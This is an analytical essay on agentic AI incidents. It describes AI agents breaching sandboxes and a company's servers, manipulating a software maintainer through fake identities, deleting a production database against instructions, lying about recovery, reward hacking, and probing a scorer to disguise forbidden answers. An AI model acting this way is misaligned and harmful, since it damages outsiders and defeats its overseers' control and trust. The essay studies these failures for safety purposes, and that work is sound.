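Whether a sandbox is secure depends on what the attacker can do. Security engineers record their assumptions about this in a threat model. A container that reliably holds a faulty program may not hold an agent that can search the container's software for flaws. Replacing a model with a more capable one therefore makes the sandbox less secure, even if the sandbox itself is unchanged.

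The risk of escape also grows with the number of attempts. If an agent has a probability *p* of escaping on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, this is about 11.5% over 122 runs and 63% over 1,000. A barrier that looks reliable in a small trial can therefore fail in ordinary use, because developers run agents in very large numbers. The risk may be higher still when agents leave each other notes, because they then don't start each run from scratch.

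When an agent defeats a barrier designed for a weaker agent, the barrier has failed and its designers have underestimated the agent. Such a case is both a containment failure and a capability failure, and no evidence about the breach will separate the two.

### AISI's test runs of July 2026

AISI was using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a problem such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on an existing range and a new one to compare the two ranges. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

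AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, all between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

An illustration reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows that the agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a public software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, then created fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. When someone warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it. It then vouched for the code from a second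 account, timing the message to look like independent feedback. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI found no evidence that the runs caused real-world harm, so they were strictly a near miss. A member of the public tested the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

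Some of the prompts were faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI lists this among the contributing factors. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside that scope. AISI therefore concluded that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour. They may still have made it more frequent.

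### The argument for blaming the boundary

Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, but he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled filters. More generally, nobody can fully predict what a capable agent will do. AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. A boundary does not depend on such predictions. If engineers enforce it from a machine that the agent cannot reach, it blocks forbidden connections whether the agent is confused, deceitful or malfunctioning. So when an agent that was meant to be contained harms an outsider, the fault lies in a missing or inadequate boundary.

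AISI (2026) accepts part of this in an October follow-up, where it wrote that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether the models behave as expected. This is a sound rule for designing a laboratory, but it does not follow that the boundary alone is at fault when a model causes harm. A zoo that loses a tiger over a low fence can reasonably blame just the fence, because nobody shaped the tiger's character. Developers do shape their models' dispositions, partly so that the models will respect limits, so when a model crosses a limit, the developer's training may be at fault as well as the tester's containment.

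Useful agents also need access, which makes the boundary harder to draw than the argument assumes. AISI's agents needed tools from the internet, and an ordinary coding agent may have good reason to propose changes to public projects. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* points out that the same exploit can be authorised against a simulated target and unauthorised against a real service, and that being able to reach a machine does not settle whether the exploit is authorised. Engineers can narrow the problem by allowing downloads and blocking uploads. But if an agent's job is to write to people, enforcing the boundary would mean distinguishing honest messages from manipulative ones. That requires judging the agent's behaviour, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

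No boundary is perfect. If every harm proves that the boundary was inadequate, every harm is a containment failure and the term cannot help anyone choose a remedy. The chance of harm on a given run is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Halving either chance halves the risk, so a developer who works only on the boundary neglects the option of making the agent less likely to attempt harm.

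The boundary also does not account for why the agent pushed against it. AISI tested all seven models with open internet access, and only two took unsanctioned actions. This comparison is rough, because the other five models had only 44 runs between them and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. But a more controlled comparison by Anthropic gave a similar result. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the company replayed the incident from one point in the recording, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0% to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.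 Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

A defender of the security argument could accept these findings and still deliberately set motive aside, as some criminologists do. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe routine activity theory, which takes the supply of likely offenders as given and explains crime by suitable targets and the lack of capable guardians. This is a practical way to find controls that somebody can change. But the theory's usual corollary is displacement, in which offenders who find one route blocked look for another. A persistent agent may also keep trying routes until it finds one the engineers overlooked, so its persistence matters even to someone interested only in boundaries.

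### Whether containment can fail where nobody intended any

If a containment failure means that a barrier failed to do what it was meant to do, AISI's open connection does not qualify. AISI states that this was not a sandbox escape. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, which protected the institute's own systems as its engineers intended. The general monitoring was not designed to watch evaluations as they ran, so it did not fail at that either. But this definition has the odd consequence that an organisation that builds no barriers could never have a containment failure, however much damage its agents did.

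Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid this by defining containment as the organisational, technical and institutional controls around the agent, its target and the setting. They count the AISI runs as failures of these controls. Their definition is broad enough to include the maintainer who rejected the code, and that control worked. But the maintainer had never agreed to take part in AISI's test, and testers cannot rely on outsiders to be vigilant.

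*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* takes a different approach and treats containment as a "system invariant". In computing, an invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout a program's operation. Before each action *a*, the system applies this rule:

Allow(*a*) = 1[*a* ∈ A] × 1[resource(*a*) ∈ W] × 1[risk(*a*) < τ] × 1[*q* is valid]

Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so one failed condition blocks the action. A is the set of permitted actions, W the list of permitted resources, τ a limit on risk, and *q* an authorisation that can expire. A separate layer enforces the rule, so it should still apply even if the sandbox is open.

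In AISI's runs, downloading a tool from GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, could have satisfied all four conditions. Proposing a code change to a stranger's project there would have failed the first condition because the task did not call for it, so the system would have blocked it without cutting off the internet. On this view, containment failed even though the sandbox held, because nothing in AISI's set-up enforced the scope of the test. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* offers only a hypothesis, which still needs testing, that such enforcement leads to fewer unauthorised actions than written instructions do. Somebody also has to list the permitted actions in advance, which is hardest for the open-ended tasks that make agents useful.

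The organisation's own standards are a better test than the designers' intentions or an ideal rule. An inspector can fault a building's owner for a missing fire door if the building code requires one. AISI says that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and its guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test. By those standards, this evaluation lacked a barrier it should have had. A missing barrier needs a different repair from a broken one. AISI had to decide when an agent may use the internet, rather than patch its virtual machines. It now requires staff to justify that access each time, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI was ready to resume most evaluation work by October, after tightening internet access, adding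 live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

In July, AISI relied on the training that developers had given its agents to keep them within scope. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because the need for that instruction had not been clear with models trained for alignment. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

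## What counts as a capability failure

AISI relied on a judgement about earlier models and probably underestimated what the new ones could do with open internet access. A capability failure can also be a shortfall, in which the agent misreads its situation, its scope or the effects of its actions. The two kinds of failure need opposite fixes, because a more capable agent would have avoided the harm from a shortfall, while the harm from capabilities that developers underestimated would not have happened with a less capable agent.

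### Too little ability or more than expected

Almost any harmful act looks incompetent in hindsight, so a definition of capability failure must consider what the agent could have known at the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives a rule for finding errors in recordings of agents' work. A step is an error if it commits the agent to a decision, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Under this rule, an agent that acts on false information from its testers does not make an error until it continues after the evidence suggests the information is false.

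The rule measures errors against the task, so it does not cover an agent that completes its task perfectly but damages a stranger's property. For harm to outsiders like this, the last condition should instead concern damage that a competent agent would have foreseen.

As models improve, harm from the two kinds of capability failure should move in opposite directions. Harm from shortfalls should fall, because better models misread fewer situations. Harm from underestimated capability should rise unless developers' estimates and controls improve as quickly as the models. That harm depends on the gap between what a model can do and what its developers assumed when they built the controls.

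The first prediction is weaker than it looks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured how consistently agents behave from run to run, how well they handle reworded requests and faulty tools, and how accurately they predict their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly. They kept safety violations out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

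People also give better agents more work. If the error rate per task halves while the number of tasks quadruples, the number of errors doubles. The prediction therefore applies to the rate of harm on tasks of a fixed difficulty, and total harm could rise even if that rate falls.

Counting incidents will not settle the matter. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents, including 92 safety failures that no attacker had triggered. Real harm followed in 87 of those 92. But the registry contains only disclosed events, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, so Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates.

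### Bias and variance in "The Hot Mess of AI"

An agent that fails through a shortfall might fail differently each time, while an agent with a wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this contrast. They borrowed a standard decomposition from statistics and applied it to many runs of one model on the same task:

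Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

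Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks a hundred times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and both fail in 20% of attempts. The consistent agent always fails the same two tasks, so it averages 0 on those and 1 on the other eight. Its squared bias is (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²)/10 = 0.2, and its variance is 0. The erratic agent fails each task in a random 20% of attempts, so it averages 0.8 on every task. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

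| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A developer could find the consistent agent's two bad tasks in one round of testing and give them to somebody else, but excluding a list of tasks wouldn't make the erratic agent safe. Running the erratic agent several times and combining the answers would help. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs combined, but they add that it is often impractical for agents acting in the world, where an action may be impossible to undo.

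Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automated tests, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

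Across these tasks, a model's errors became more incoherent the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions prompt longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

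Hägele and colleagues read the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their illustration, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Whether an incoherent agent is a harmless one

Incoherence does not guarantee safety, as the nuclear example shows and the researchers acknowledge. It is harder to tell whether a high incoherence score makes a bad disposition less likely. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a ratio cannot show this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", but that is no reason to believe it will not pursue goals contrary to its users' interests.

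Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would still be preferable, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies and over time. That is somewhat reassuring about plots that require many copies to cooperate for months, but less so about a single deletion or break-in, which one run can complete.

The measure also depends on how often a harmful act occurs, whatever its cause. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of doing harm on each run, and each run counts as either safe or harmful. The squared bias is then *p*² and the variance *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence equals 1 − *p*. In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5's attack rate of 83% would give an incoherence of 17%, and another model's rate of 13% would give 87%. Yet an attack by the second model could be as purposeful as one by Mythos 5. In the discussion under RobertM's post,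 a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The team had not studied whether a model's errors within one run serve a common plan, which matters more to the victim of a sustained attack.

Bias also does not necessarily indicate a bad disposition. The consistent agent in the example might lack the skill for two of its tasks. RobertM makes this objection to the optimiser experiment, in which the smaller models missed the target because they could not follow the correct path, not because they preferred a different one.

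Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model's deception would show up as bias, since the model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. RobertM replies that the model would look friendly while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right about the model's behavior as a whole, but a developer testing it before release sees only its behavior in tests.

Even the finding about long reasoning has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support fewer of the available answers than a long one. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, and the result would be weak evidence about the models.

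Hägele and colleagues identify the most important limit of their results for agents that break rules to finish a task. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe their test tasks had no meaningful flaw of the second kind. Where the objective is flawed, they worry that this second part of the bias would dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Reward hacking is such a case, so the experiments give no reason to expect it to become a matter of random accidents. The team reaches the same conclusion and recommends more work on reward hacking.

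Greater ability can also outweigh lower coherence. *Notes on the "hot mess" theory of AI misalignment* quotes an earlier suggestion by Sohl-Dickstein that the ability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By that formula, a model with ten times the ability and half the coherence would apply five times as much ability to its objective.

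### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The deletion looks at first like a plain capability failure. *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (Fortune, 2025) reports that the agent wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (SFist, 2025) adds that the agent had been told to show all proposed changes before making them.

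Most of the story comes from Lemkin's social media posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents it as his claim. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he later recovered it anyway. The agent's statement could have come from ignorance or deception. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation, which said that a rollback reverses database changes but described its effect on the "development environment", so an agent could honestly have doubted that it would work on a live database. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data, which are harder to attribute to a gap in the documentation.

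The deletion is harder to attribute to a lack of capability, because an agent can obey a freeze by doing nothing. It was a capability failure only if the agent lost track of the freeze or did not realise that its command would alter live data. If the agent remembered the freeze, understood the command and ran it anyway, the cause was its disposition.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes separating these explanations by rerunning failures with two changes. The investigator first repeats the relevant instruction just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. The investigator can also give the agent an explicit way to request more information. If the agent uses it and then doesn't take the harmful step, it had originally failed to check. Failures that persist after both changes suggest a problem with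 the model's values. The post predicts that forgetting causes most of the incoherence in long runs, but offers no experiment to confirm it.

However, repeating an instruction adds emphasis as well as reminding the agent, and an agent that gives little weight to its user's wishes may comply when the user insists. An agent that behaves well after a reminder may therefore have a weak disposition to obey rather than a poor memory.

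The agent's explanation does not help much to classify the failure. It said that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. If it mistook the empty results for a fault and tried to repair the database, it misread the situation, which would be a capability shortfall. But Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already stated what the agent had done wrong, so the agent could have produced a fitting confession without any record of why it acted. Lemkin also said that an apology the agent wrote at his request contained falsehoods or half-truths.

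Lemkin had complained of unrequested changes and invented data earlier in the project, so the deletion was unlikely to be an isolated mistake. But a model could repeatedly lose track of instructions or repeatedly disregard them. The evidence supports calling the deletion a failure to follow an explicit instruction, but does not establish which of these caused it. A more capable model would keep track of the instruction but might still disregard it.

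Masad did not wait to find out whether the agent had forgotten the freeze or disobeyed it. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Apparently the freeze was only an instruction and no software enforced it, since the agent could still run the command. Separating the databases protects the live one in either case.

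### Measuring ability with safeguards removed

Developers test a model before deciding how to control it, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. When testing for dangerous skills, they often weaken the model's safeguards first, because refusals hide ability. If a model could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses three-quarters of them, it will score 15%. A developer who relies on that score will greatly underestimate what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals for this reason in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It describes them as routine testing of the "underlying cyber capabilities" of an internal research model.

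Removing a model's safeguards makes the measurement more accurate but also makes the test more dangerous, because the model is freer to attack than in ordinary use and its developers do not yet know how well it can do so. They must build an environment that will contain the model before they have the test results. To decide how secure to make it, they can extrapolate from older models or leave a wide margin for error.

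If a test shows that a model is more able than the designers assumed, it also gives reason to doubt the test environment. OpenAI's agents got online from a test environment that, according to OpenAI (2026), gave them no direct internet access. *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* (Small, 2026) quotes the company's later report as concluding that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The test was meant to reveal such abilities safely, but the company learned of them through an accident. Every other environment built on the old estimate of the model's abilities then needs to be reassessed. So do the test scores, since a model that can leave the test can look up answers instead of working them out.

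However, a breach does not prove that anyone underestimated the model. The designers might have known that it could find new flaws and accepted the risk, or they might not have considered the matter. Telling these cases apart requires documents from before the test, such as its threat model. The date of a decision also matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders to the alert of 27 June traced it to agents that were using their message board to move through OpenAI's network. The company then had evidence of what its agents could do, so its later decisions underestimated them only if the people making those decisions had not understood the evidence.

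### Whether ability can be a fault

On one view, greater ability is only a condition that makes actual faults matter, such as a weak barrier or a disposition to ignore limits. Developers deliberately train agents to find software flaws, and the same skill helps defenders repair them. Similarly, if a carmaker fits a stronger engine and keeps the old brakes, the engine is not defective, even though the car would have stopped safely with the weaker one. Kumar and colleagues take a similar position, writing that agent failures are system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

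Some abilities may well be so dangerous that a developer should not create them before it can control them. Creating one too early is a fault in the developer's decision, not in the ability, because the decision would be just as reckless if the model never used what it had learned.

Underestimating a system's capability is best understood as a failure of judgement by the people who designed the controls. An investigator can find out whether it contributed to an incident by asking what those people would have done with an accurate estimate. If they would have built a stronger barrier or postponed the test, the misjudgement contributed. If they would have gone ahead unchanged, the fault lies in the barrier or in the decision to accept the risk. In AISI's case the misjudgement probably did contribute, because the institute tightened its rules on internet access once it saw what the agents had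 done.

A shortfall in ability can be a defect in the ordinary sense. Someone who buys a coding agent can reasonably expect it to keep track of an instruction not to touch the live database, just as a car buyer expects the brakes to work. The seller may also be at fault for offering the agent for work it could not do safely, and the user for relying on it. But the system itself fell short of what its job required, unlike an agent that was only more capable than anyone expected.

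## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under the three descriptions

The Hugging Face intrusion is much better documented than the Replit deletion, for which the evidence comes largely from one customer's posts. OpenAI published a technical report, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs, and outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. These sources mostly agree about what the agents did but disagree about what the agents were looking for, and the facts support more than one classification of the failure.

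### Blocked tasks and a message board

On 8 May 2026, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the files. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory and was shared by many agents. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

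Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software, so they could do this without hacking anything.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with the help of the notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the training and testing continued.

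On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test found a new flaw that let them give the shared login administrator access. The next day, responders traced the port-scanning alert to agents using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They shut the server down, brought a rebuilt one online on 6 July, removed the shared login from new runs and told JFrog about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it nine days before the rebuild.

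### The attack and its discovery

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server again early on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. OpenAI had just launched new ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had budgets large enough to work for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack used an internal research model OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

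Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board used in July to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The flaw it had to exploit could not reveal the flag, so it asked other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

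On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files, including more credentials. By the afternoon, another agent could run its own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, read some private data and copied four private code repositories.

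About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them joined quickly. Hugging Face's own figures show a similar burst of activity, with 7,677 of roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions falling on 11 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026).

Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the start of the intrusion at 9 July, two days before OpenAI says the compromise began. The timeline includes a first stage in which the agents worked through other parties' systems to reach a launching point. One of these systems was an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

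At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but did not know whose. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

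OpenAI found the connection through a separate event. On 19 July, its monitoring raised an alert about agents' activity inside its own network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

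### What the agents sought

Hugging Face's first disclosure describes what the intruder did but gives no purpose. At that point the company was still considering whether the attacker had used an unrestricted model or had bypassed the restrictions on a commercial one. Its later reconstruction matched commands to evaluation submissions, which ties the intrusion to a test, but logs of commands can't show what an agent expected to gain by running them.

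According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and tried to steal those solutions instead of solving the tasks themselves. Some of what they took fits this explanation. They downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded instead that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But under their instructions, only an exploit of the specified flaw would count. After reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the agents also believed that the scorer would check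 how they had obtained the flag. They were trying to make a forbidden answer look legitimate, so they needed to know what the scorer would examine.

OpenAI had never switched on such a check. According to the investigators, any of these agents could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks.

The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several motives.

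| What the agent hoped for, or why it joined | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

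About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that wanted the record of an earlier attempt might have been after the answer, or after clues about how the scorer had treated that attempt. Often the agents had no clear plan and only hoped to find something useful. This is still better evidence of motive than OpenAI's report provides, because that report has no comparable count of what the agents wrote as they joined.

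None of these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, but they differ in how culpable they make the conduct look. An agent that looks up an answer may honestly misunderstand what its task allows, and OpenAI concedes that developers often want agents to find shortcuts. An agent that studies a scorer to disguise a forbidden answer is much less likely to be unaware that the answer is forbidden.

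### Agents that saw the limit

The agents' written reasoning supports this. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their conduct was unintended, and often found them. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

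The report describes one agent that recognised the dataset uploads as malicious and refused outright to take part. A second agent noticed that a stolen credential would let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using its other stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, calling this social engineering, and the other agent complied. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work, so the number that refused is unknown.

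The veto is the most informative of these cases because it shows that the agents could recognise a limit and act on it. They treated an unwanted email as going too far even while they were breaking into a company's servers. But their concerns rarely stopped the attack itself. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

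The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and overstated how well the agents coordinated. If so, the agents' knowing misconduct may be worse than the report suggests.

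### The case for an alignment failure

OpenAI's review of its training runs is the best evidence that the agents' dispositions were at fault. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent instead gained access to the hidden copy, included it in its submission and received a positive reward. Another agent, which took administrator rights to alter a timestamp, also received a positive reward.

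OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply.

Willison suspects that the key to what went wrong is that the trouble began in a training run. According to OpenAI, the July agents that set up the new message board had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. They may therefore have been rewarded for using both.

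This would explain why so many agents carried on after noting that they had left the scope of their task, which security flaws in a server do not explain. Simple reward hacking does not explain everything the agents did either. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to run risky experiments whose results could help only the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. One agent agreed to end its run early for this purpose after other agents urged it to, even though it had a very large budget left.

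OpenAI attributes the cooperation to earlier training with an official collaboration tool, which rewarded agents for helping one another. The habit carried over to a setting where OpenAI wanted them to work alone. This looks more like goal misgeneralisation than a flawed reward, because rewarding collaboration may have been sensible in the earlier training.

The training evidence is limited because it comes only from OpenAI. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. OpenAI's review shows that misconduct was rewarded and became more frequent, but not that the rewards caused the increase. To establish that, the company would have to repeat the training without those rewards.

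The disposition also depended strongly on circumstances. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that even more, between 30% and 40% of all the tasks, cannot be solved by the intended route. If they are right, models must have passed some of those tasks in other ways. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In preliminary tests, they compromised infrastructure far less often under the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The agents had an unwanted disposition, but knowing that alone would not have been enough to predict when it would lead to an attack.

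### The case for a containment failure

The agents reached Hugging Face because the barriers left a route to the internet open. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to go online directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it as designed. The agent then got out through the package server, which had the internet connection that the sandbox lacked.

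The same server accounts for the scale of the attack as well as the escape, because it helped the agents pool what they found. Artifactory is not designed to hide its users' activity from one another, so agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes could see traces of each other's work. Giving each agent its own server would not have removed the flaws in the software, but it would have made it much harder for agents to share their findings.

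People at OpenAI saw part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The first repair only removed the shared login and blocked the routes that agents had used to become administrators, and the agents found another way to reach the internet and another way to leave messages. OpenAI does not say why staff let the run continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that port scanning seemed normal for agents taking a hacking test.

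OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company makes this claim knowing exactly what the monitoring needed to catch. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and no one acted on the warning of 27 June.

Hugging Face's barriers failed too. Two weaknesses in its systems let an uploaded dataset run code, and it closed both after the attack. Those barriers were supposed to keep intruders out, so this was an ordinary security failure. Hugging Face had not agreed to help contain another company's agents, and its weaknesses do not make OpenAI's containment any better.

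The barriers do not explain how the agents used their access. The first outside page that OpenAI records them reaching on 8 July was a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project, and they could have stopped at reading such pages. The agent that refused to join the attack had access to the same message board as those that attacked, so the open route alone cannot explain why they behaved differently.

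### Two kinds of capability failure

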